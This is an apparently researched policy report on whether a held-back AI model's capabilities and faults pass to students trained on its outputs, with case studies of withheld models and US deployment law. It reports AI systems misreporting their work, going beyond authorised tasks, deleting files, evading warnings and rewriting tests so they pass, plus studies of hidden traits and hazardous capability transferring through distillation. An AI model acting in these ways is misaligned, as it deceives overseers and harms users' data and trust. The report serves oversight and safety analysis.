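$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach if it trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The ratio $r$ compares the teacher's loss with $\widetilde{L}_S$, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

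In the formula, the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a shortfall that measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a very large student with unlimited data would match its teacher. But the two factors before that bracket grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

A better teacher can produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a teacher has a loss of 2.4 and its student's loss is 0.2 higher, at 2.6. A better teacher has a loss of 2.2, but the same student imitates it less well, so the student's loss is 0.5 higher, at 2.7. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the capacity gap depends on how well each model can learn, and that a difference in size is only one way for it to arise.

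The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, even if one was much larger. A board that wants to know how useful a held-back model would be as a teacher should look at its performance rather than its parameter count.

The study also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough data or computing power. Distillation saves resources only when the data or computing used to train the student is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. The members of a joint lab have already paid for the teacher, so a government that wants its own student meets the second condition.

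These students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during their main training, and the researchers tested them on how well they predicted text. The formula's constants wouldn't apply to a capable model that trains briefly on reasoning traces, but Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with such models in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They had one model write long, self-checking solutions to 7,500 maths problems and another write short ones. They trained ten students on each set and averaged their scores over five maths tests. The table gives the results for the six Qwen students.

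| Student | After short solutions | After long solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 19.5 | 14.8 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | +13.7 |

The four Llama students followed the same pattern, changing from loss to gain somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The effect of using a larger teacher also depended on the student's size. The smallest Qwen student scored 3.5 points lower with a 72-billion-parameter teacher than with a 3-billion-parameter one, while the 32-billion-parameter student scored 6.5 points higher.

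Small models can still learn from strong ones. Li and colleagues compared two kinds of training data with each other, and a student can gain from both. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on over 100 times as many examples and reached 83.9% on MATH-500. Li and colleagues also found that mixing one part long solutions with four parts short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

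So a joint lab can't rely on the capacity gap for protection. A government can mix in easier data, and if its student model is too weak to learn from the held-back model, it can usually find a larger open model to train instead.

### Hazardous capability and the accusations of 2026

Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs. In one chemical domain, this closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model, and the share rose with a stronger safeguarded model and more data. A lab's outputs could therefore make an outside model more dangerous even if the lab screens every answer for danger.

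The largest alleged transfers were reported without any measurement of what the recipients gained. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said they mainly targeted coding, the use of software tools, and agentic reasoning, which means planning and carrying out a task over many steps.

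Anthropic also claimed that rapid advances at these companies depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. But its post gives no test scores for any company's model with and without the Claude data. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the data helped, either. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train its own student models, but 150 times the number in *s1*. Some of the exchanges were only grades for other text, not worked answers. The exchanges could have made a large difference or almost none, depending on what they contained and how DeepSeek used them.

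According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If that is accurate, it suggests that MiniMax valued Claude's outputs and expected to learn more from the newer model, but it doesn't show that MiniMax actually learned more.

Measuring the gain from a particular batch of outputs would be difficult even with the companies' cooperation, because a model can also learn from another model's outputs that are already on the web. Guo and colleagues, writing before Anthropic's accusation, said that DeepSeek had trained an earlier base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added answers from OpenAI's models. But they acknowledged that some of the web pages contained a significant number of such answers, and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them.

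### What changes the share

A student model's starting ability, which depends on more than its size, affects how much it can recover. Li and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths learned more easily from long solutions and large teachers than the general version of the same size. They suspect that small general models know too little maths. So a government with a good maths model could get much more from a file of mathematical traces than one with a mediocre model of the same size.

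The subject and the volume of data also matter. Besides DeepSeek's own student, the results table in *s1* includes Bespoke-32B, a model of the same size whose developers used only 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The shares below use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting point for both models. They are approximate because the two teams may have started from slightly different versions of Qwen2.5-32B and chose their examples differently.

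| Test | Score before | After 17,000 examples | After 800,000 | Teacher | Share recovered with 17,000 | Share recovered with 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 69% | 86% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 68% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 40% | 58% |

The students recovered less of the gap in science than in maths, plausibly because the science questions depend more on facts, which a student can't work out by reasoning for longer. The 2023 results are consistent with this, since the students' factual knowledge improved only when the training data was about the right kind of fact.

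About 2% of the data produced 80% of the improvement on AIME. If the board in the invented case cut the government's request from 800,000 traces to 17,000, the government could still get most of the benefit in maths. Judging by *s1*, even a limit of 1,000 carefully chosen traces might not prevent this. The extra data did more for science, where the share rose from 40% to 58%, so a volume limit may be more effective for some subjects than for others.

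Reasoning traces help student models that are strong enough to use them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 73.0 after training on long solutions and 59.3 after training on short solutions to the same problems. The traces don't explain the whole gap, because the long solutions also came from a model specialized in reasoning, while the short ones did not. Still, a lab that released only short solutions would probably transfer less capability to a recipient with a strong student model.

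Most of these measurements used teacher models from 2024 and early 2025, and questions with short answers that are easy to check. None of the experiments tested the ability to do long tasks with software tools, which Anthropic says its rivals most wanted. A student model could do well in a maths competition and still fail partway through a week-long programming task.

Using the student's own earlier score as the baseline can also overstate what the held-back model adds. The member government could instead train the student on traces from the best open model, without asking the joint lab for anything. The held-back model adds only the difference between that student and one trained on the lab's traces. This difference may be close to zero if the held-back model is no better than open ones, but it could be large if the model is well ahead of everything outside the lab and the student is good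 enough to learn from it.

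## Do a held-back model's faults pass to models trained on its outputs?

A lab may pause a model because of how it behaves rather than what it can do. Suppose the held-back model in the invented case is excellent at maths but, when it works on a computer, tends to delete files that its users only wanted it to check. Suppose also that the 800,000 traces are all solutions to maths problems, so none of them shows a deleted file. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the member government's student could still learn the bad habit along with the maths, especially if it starts from the same base model as the teacher.

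### Traits hidden in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the most surprising form of this in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper the following year. They named it subliminal learning: a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection to the trait. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment in five steps:

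1. They gave a model a trait through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. One such prompt tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. This teacher continued sequences of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. A filter removed every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
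4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers, without the prompt about owls. This copy was the student.
5. They asked the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and compared it with a control student that had trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

The largest reported effect came from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump. Its student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, named him in about 78% of its answers, against about 0.06% for the control student. Most effects were smaller, and students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Google's Gemma model showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost none.

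A simple classifier trained by van der Weijden and colleagues could barely tell a biased teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect with misaligned teachers as well as teachers that preferred certain animals. They also found it in computer code and in reasoning traces, which are what the member government wants, as well as in numbers. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through a fine-tuning service that no longer exists, so outsiders can't rerun them, and the reproduction covered only preferences. A later paper by other researchers, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), reports that animal preferences passed through all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks. But the results were sometimes erratic. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales passed on almost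 every time and a preference for giraffes never did.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain how a list of numbers can carry a trait. It applies when a teacher and a student start with identical weights and the student takes one small training step. A simplified version fits in two lines.

Suppose the teacher's training has moved its weights by a small amount $d$. Its outputs on the dataset then change by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. The student takes one step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

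$$s = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, d$$

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two steps together:

$$d \cdot s = \eta\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change leaves no trace in the dataset ($Jd = 0$). If $d$ was a training step towards loving owls, the student's step also goes towards loving owls. The inputs could be numbers, code or random noise, because the argument doesn't depend on their subject. The starting weights do matter, because a student that starts from different weights has a different $J$, and the product could then be negative.

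Real training takes thousands of steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over many steps, using small networks for recognising handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones that stood for nothing. The teacher learned to read digits. The student, which started from the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would get about 10%. About 78% of its training steps pointed towards reading digits, though only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched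 the spare outputs just as well as before.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity, and pushing the activity that way changes the model's behaviour. They found that a system prompt about loving cats acts much like this kind of push, and that the student learns nearly the same push from the numbers. Different models represent the same idea in different directions. A push that made a model better at predicting its own biased numbers helped much less, or made predictions worse, with numbers from another model.

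The same dependence appears when the teacher only scores the student's work. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge can pass a preference to a student through the scores it gives during reinforcement learning. They detected no transfer when the judge and student were built on different models. A joint lab that lent out its held-back model as a judge would have the same reason to ask which model the recipient was training.

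Faults are less likely to pass between models with different base models, but they still can. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which natural-language text carried a trait between different architectures. That study suggests earlier attempts failed partly because they used numbers. A joint lab's traces would mostly be natural language.

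### Doubts about the number experiments

Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Its "rank" controls how much the additional weights can express. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased, and disappeared when all the weights were trained. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning in language models only with low-rank training. A government might therefore avoid the problem by training all of its student's weights. But the digit networks learned subliminally even when all their weights were trained, so LoRA isn't always necessary for the effect.

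The trait also depended on the system prompt. In Nief and colleagues' tests, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After it trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at the best rank. Without Qwen's usual system prompt, the same student's rate was 12.9%.

They take this as evidence that the effect is fragile, which is fair, but it also means a test can miss the effect. Vo and colleagues trained a chain of ten students, each on numbers written by the model before it. The original teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth student never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift towards the teacher on every question. When the researchers added this shift to an untouched copy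 of the model, the copy began to mention owls even without the system prompt. They picked two of their three chains because the teachers wrote plenty of usable data, so the trait may not usually fade at this rate.

### Destructive agents and cheating programmers

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested an unsafe trait, which is closer to the invented case than a harmless fondness for owls. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer deleting things, using 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories and writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe". They then trained a student, which started as the same Llama model, on the remaining plans.

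The researchers then put the student in a simulated workplace where its actions took effect and it could investigate before acting. They compared it with a control student whose teacher had learned the same tasks, but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

| Model | First real action was destructive | Something was destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
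| Control student | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

A second model checked the filtered plans more carefully, looking for any hint of destruction. It removed one in 1,200, and the students trained on the rest were no safer. Dang and colleagues couldn't find what transmitted the habit. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the selection of tasks that remained may have held a pattern that wasn't visible in any single plan. But the filter kept most of the larger models' plans, and those models still passed the habit on.

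The students generally obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction. Results also varied widely between runs. In a simpler test without real consequences, three students trained the same way chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of tasks. Three Qwen students of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5% on that test, up from 16.2% for Qwen before training. That rise of 9.3 points is much smaller than the Llama students' 34 points, and one of the Qwen students scored below Qwen's starting rate.

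Some faults can pass to a new model without a hidden channel because they are in the training data itself, and a routine filter doesn't remove them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a program, and gave it access to the file that tested the program. Sometimes it cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that any answer passed. The researchers kept the attempts that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and these included cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the final 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200.

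Students trained on this file rarely cheated at first, so an evaluator who checked them straight after distillation would have found almost nothing wrong. They then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for passing the test. Two Qwen models that hadn't learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone cheated on 80 to 90% of puzzles at their peak. A Llama model of similar size never began to cheat regularly. The teacher and students came from different companies, so the effect didn't require a shared base model.

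Removing every cheat isn't always enough either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout prompted a model to cheat on programming tasks, kept only the answers in which it didn't cheat, and trained on those without the prompt. The model cheated more afterwards. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers checked many by hand. Some of the reasoning still looked suspicious. According to the paper's discussion, half the traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more but reduced cheating in two GPT-4.1 models that already cheated often. A student may therefore learn to think about cheating from a trace that ends in an honest answer, and the member government's request includes the reasoning.

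### When distillation leaves an ability behind

Distillation can also remove a dangerous ability. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn an ability, such as helping someone build a weapon. Existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model trained on such a model's outputs can learn from it without acquiring the hidden ability.

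They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's outputs. To try to restore the Korean, they fine-tuned both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The new model relearned it far more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. Experiments that suppressed multiplication and division gave similar results, though less so when the suppression had damaged the suppressed model's addition and subtraction.

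Another of their experiments shows why the random start matters. They trained a copy of the original bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of a model that knew only English, but it still relearned Korean quickly. A student that started with random weights and was trained to match the same English-only model did not. The copy's starting weights encoded knowledge of Korean that the training had not removed. Starting weights matter for much the same reason in subliminal learning, where a student needs weights like its teacher's to pick up a hidden signal.

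Training a model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets the noise's strength. A higher $\alpha$ discards more of the old weights, which makes the ability harder to restore but means the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, the method worked as well as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while perfect filtering would need them for all of it.

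The method worked less well in a more realistic test, which used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The hazardous knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

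A joint lab could use this method to release a safer student if the fault is a specific ability that the lab can suppress first. The experiments didn't test habits such as reckless deletion. The method also wouldn't help much with the government's request, because the government would fine-tune an existing model, which may have gained the dangerous ability from other training. Kaunismaa and colleagues could recover hazardous capability from a safeguarded model's outputs, probably because their student was an open model that already had some chemistry knowledge.

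### What a board should find out first

Before it releases the traces, the board should ask which model the government intends to train. The risk would be highest if that model were a copy of the held-back model from before it developed the fault. A joint lab's members might well have such a copy if the lab had shared an earlier version. The engineers' 32-billion-parameter student is at less risk because it can't start with the weights of a much larger teacher. But Dang and colleagues saw destruction rise from 25.0% to 40.9% of episodes when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on their 8-billion-parameter teacher's outputs, although they ran no control student of that size.

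Cleaning the data may reduce the hidden part of the risk. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the data, or shuffling the numbers in it, destroys the signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method for finding and blocking the signal without harming the student's performance. Paraphrasing wouldn't remove a cheating solution or a plan to pass the tests by any means, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

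The student therefore needs its own tests, under several system prompts and again after any reinforcement learning. These tests could be too narrow if they cover only the teacher's exact fault. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers with a favourite colour sometimes produced students that preferred a similar colour.

The board votes before the government trains its student, so that student can't be tested first. Before the vote, the lab could train trial students from the government's base model and compare them with students trained on traces from a model without the fault. It would need several of each. If Dang and colleagues had trained only the student that chose destruction in 8.8% of tasks, they would have had little warning that another would do so in 59.8%.

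## What has happened when companies held a model back but released its products?

Companies already make the choices that the board faces in the invented case, and in the United States they mostly make them alone. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 after a voluntary safety review with the government, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* quotes a White House official stressing that "no such permission is required or granted". Since 2025, companies have published proofs, shipped a large program and given away student models while the model behind them was still private. They usually held the model back because it was unfinished rather than because they had found a fault. The exception is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which is therefore the closest match to a model that a joint lab has paused. It is also the case where the public knows least about what OpenAI did with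 the model afterwards.

### Proofs from unreleased models

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that eleven mathematicians drew from their own unpublished research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented the attempts and acknowledged that the proofs are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI first claimed that six of the proofs were probably right, then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*.

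In May, OpenAI shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which it had found while evaluating an unreleased model. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Around the start of August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which gives results on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, produced all ten.

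The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found the solutions and that people then used it to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Finally, according to OpenAI, the model formalised the results, translating them into a language that lets a computer check every step.

Mathematicians can check a formalised proof without using the model or trusting OpenAI, but they can't check how the company chose which results to publish. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success, so the ten results are poor evidence of how reliable the model is.

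OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about a month after the model's proofs became public. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public had no access to this capability during the month when only the proofs were available.

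That supports treating most proofs as ordinary business, but a proof's subject still matters. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the fields where Astra has produced results, and lattice problems underlie some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A proof that weakened such encryption could do harm without anyone using the model. Other companies will face the same question, since Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, and one of those advances came from an unreleased research version of a model.

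In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), warned that the unformalised results could contain errors. Mathematicians had good reason to take the warning seriously, because the First Proof claim had earlier been withdrawn.

The release is more than twice as large as the 300 proofs in the invented case, and not far short of the 1,000 examples that were enough to train the student in *s1*. A finished manuscript would probably teach a student less than a reasoning trace, because it usually leaves out the false starts and checks that a trace includes. But as *s1* showed, errors alone might not spoil the manuscripts as training data.

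### A program written before the model's release

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) disclosed that he had used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of Bun's translation from the programming language Zig to Rust. Memory errors had kept crashing the Zig version, and Rust catches many such errors before a program runs.

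About 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 11 days and wrote over a million lines of code, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*. Sumner estimated that a human team would have needed about a year. The models wrote 690 million tokens and read far more, which would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Willison noted that Sumner didn't have to pay this because he worked for Anthropic.

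Sumner's working copy of the code was public on GitHub by early May, well before he published his explanation. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* quotes his 5 May reply to critics, in which he said there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". On 17 June, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, that ran on the Rust port. Sumner published his account three weeks later, and wrote that "barely anyone noticed" the change, apart from a faster start on Linux.

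For two weeks of that time, outsiders could install a program that ran on Fable 5's code but couldn't use the model itself. On 12 June, IBTimes UK reported, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, and both stayed offline until 1 July.

These people took on the risk of mistakes in the code Fable 5 had written, without gaining its ability to write more. A million lines in 11 days is about 90,000 lines a day, too many for one person to read closely, so a reviewer has to rely mainly on automated tests. The port fixed 128 bugs, and its quiet launch suggests that it worked well, but neither fact would rule out a flaw that a model had hidden on purpose. If a lab had paused a model for deceptive behaviour, its board would have reason to be warier of a large program than of a formalised proof, because a computer can check every step of the proof.

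### The students of Llama 4 Behemoth

When Meta announced its Llama 4 family in 2025, it released two student models, Scout and Maverick, for download but held back their teacher, Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Meta said it was "not yet releasing" Behemoth because training hadn't finished.

Behemoth has nearly 2 trillion parameters, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on Meta's statements. Maverick has 400 billion. Meta said that it had "codistilled" Maverick from Behemoth, which means training a student model while its teacher is still learning, and that this had substantially improved Maverick's test results. Composio's *Notes on Llama 4* reproduces the passage. Like Hinton and colleagues ten years earlier, Meta combined the teacher's probabilities with the correct answers, but it changed the balance between the two during training.

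Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta never released Behemoth and abandoned it because it performed poorly. Meta had earlier claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on maths and science tests. Lockwood's page is one person's notes, so the reason for the cancellation is less certain than Behemoth's role as a teacher.

If he is right, a model can be too disappointing to release and still be useful for training other models, so a board can't assume that an abandoned model has little to pass on.

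Meta's decision resembles the engineers' request in the invented case, though Maverick is more than twelve times the size of their student model. Cancelling Behemoth couldn't undo what Maverick had already learned from it. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explains that Meta's licence allowed non-commercial use, and commercial use by businesses with fewer than 700 million monthly users. Maverick's release did little harm if Behemoth's only fault was poor performance. If Meta had cancelled Behemoth over a dangerous behaviour, it could not have recalled the student models.

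### GPT-6.1 Astra and its relatives

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

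OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, before the developer teaches it to act as an assistant. Keeping it would make sense if the faults came from the later stages, but OpenAI would need to test any new version for the same behaviour.

OpenAI evidently held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it couldn't trust the model to stay within its task, not simply because the model was powerful. It had already released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also met the Critical threshold, with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

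Another related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had come out one day after the announcement. It was the first model of the 6.1 series to reach the public, according to Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. That comparison is with the Astra released on 3 September, not the one OpenAI had just shelved.

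The names are easy to mix up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives the safety figures below, then discusses Astra's results as if they belonged to the shelved model. They almost certainly belong to GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's launch page uses that model for comparison.

| Model | Failed a safety stress test while using a computer | Tried to get around a warning |
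|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

Neither the timing nor the shared version number is evidence that the shelved Astra was used to train Sol. Two models may share a version number only because they went through similar training or belonged to the same round of releases.

If there was such a link, these tests would be a sensible place to look for its effects, because they check Sol for something close to Astra's fault. Sol did much better than its predecessor but still tried to get around a warning in nearly a quarter of cases. Stress tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so this figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal use.

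On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model. Between shelving the earlier model and releasing Astra, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems, then resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a new frontier model. It is unclear from Bloomberg's report whether Astra is the 6.1 base model after more training or a largely separate model.

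*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the summary of alignment tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which also has a section on "blocker deception". GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.1 Astra had also given poor accounts of its work. The new models may have inherited the problem from it, or similar training may have produced the problem in both cases.

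### Which model taught which?

Of these companies, Meta disclosed the most about a teacher model, but its account left gaps. The passage that Composio reproduces names only Maverick as Behemoth's student, while *The Llama 4 Herd* describes Behemoth as the teacher of both Maverick and Scout. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists the details of the distillation as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't be sure how many students Behemoth had or calculate how much of its ability they acquired.

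The system card for GPT-6 Astra discloses less. Its section on training mentions only "diverse datasets" and doesn't name a teacher model. A later section, on resistance to malicious instructions, says that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated agent that attacks models to find their weaknesses. So at least one other model helped train Astra, in this case to make it safer.

Test scores can't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol was trained on GPT-6 Astra's outputs. It could have come close to Astra by learning from those outputs, or OpenAI could have improved GPT-6 Sol's training without using a teacher model.

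Examining a product reveals little about which model helped make it. In July, Willison searched the files of his copy of Claude Code and found version 1.4.0 of Bun, when the newest version on GitHub was 1.3.14. This convinced him that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust port, but he couldn't tell from the version number which model had written the code. Anthropic credits Claude Code in its description of Sumner's talk about the rewrite but doesn't name a model. The public knows about Fable 5's part because Sumner chose to disclose it.

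Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose their training methods, because the details would help rivals. They also know that outputs are valuable. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2, according to the passages that thezvi quotes. Those protections are aimed at outsiders, and a company can still train one of its own models on another's outputs without telling anyone. Without access to a joint lab's training records, most of its members would not know about this either, and they might unknowingly approve a new model that a model they had paused had helped to train.

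## Do AI laws and company policies treat these transfers as deployment?

American AI laws mostly don't treat these transfers as deployment. California's law counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, and so does a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. A bill in Congress uses nearly the same words. Under these definitions, a lab could send a file of reasoning traces to another government without deploying anything, because the file isn't a model. New York's legislature passed a much broader definition in 2025 but replaced it less than a year later.

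These laws were written with companies in mind. New York's list of possible developers includes corporations and joint ventures but ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a lab owned by several governments may fall outside it. The definitions still matter, because such a lab's lawyers would probably start from wording that legislatures have already debated.

### New York's definition of 2025

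The 2025 text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined "deploy" as either using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to third parties (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). Running a model inside the lab therefore counted as deployment unless it was done to train or develop the model, to evaluate it or other frontier models, or to comply with the law.

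The exception for evaluation covers "the frontier model or other frontier models", but the exception for development covers only "the frontier model". Read literally, these exceptions would let a lab use its held-back model to test a different model without deploying it, but using it to write training data for a different model would count as deployment. The lab in the invented case would therefore have deployed its model as soon as it began to generate traces for the member government, before it transferred any files. Writing the 300 proofs would also have been deployment, unless the lab was doing it to evaluate the model.

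The literal reading, which treats writing synthetic data as a release, is hard to dismiss because the drafters extended one exception to other models but not the exception next to it. A developer could still object that this is ordinary development work and that the legislature can't have meant to regulate it as a release.

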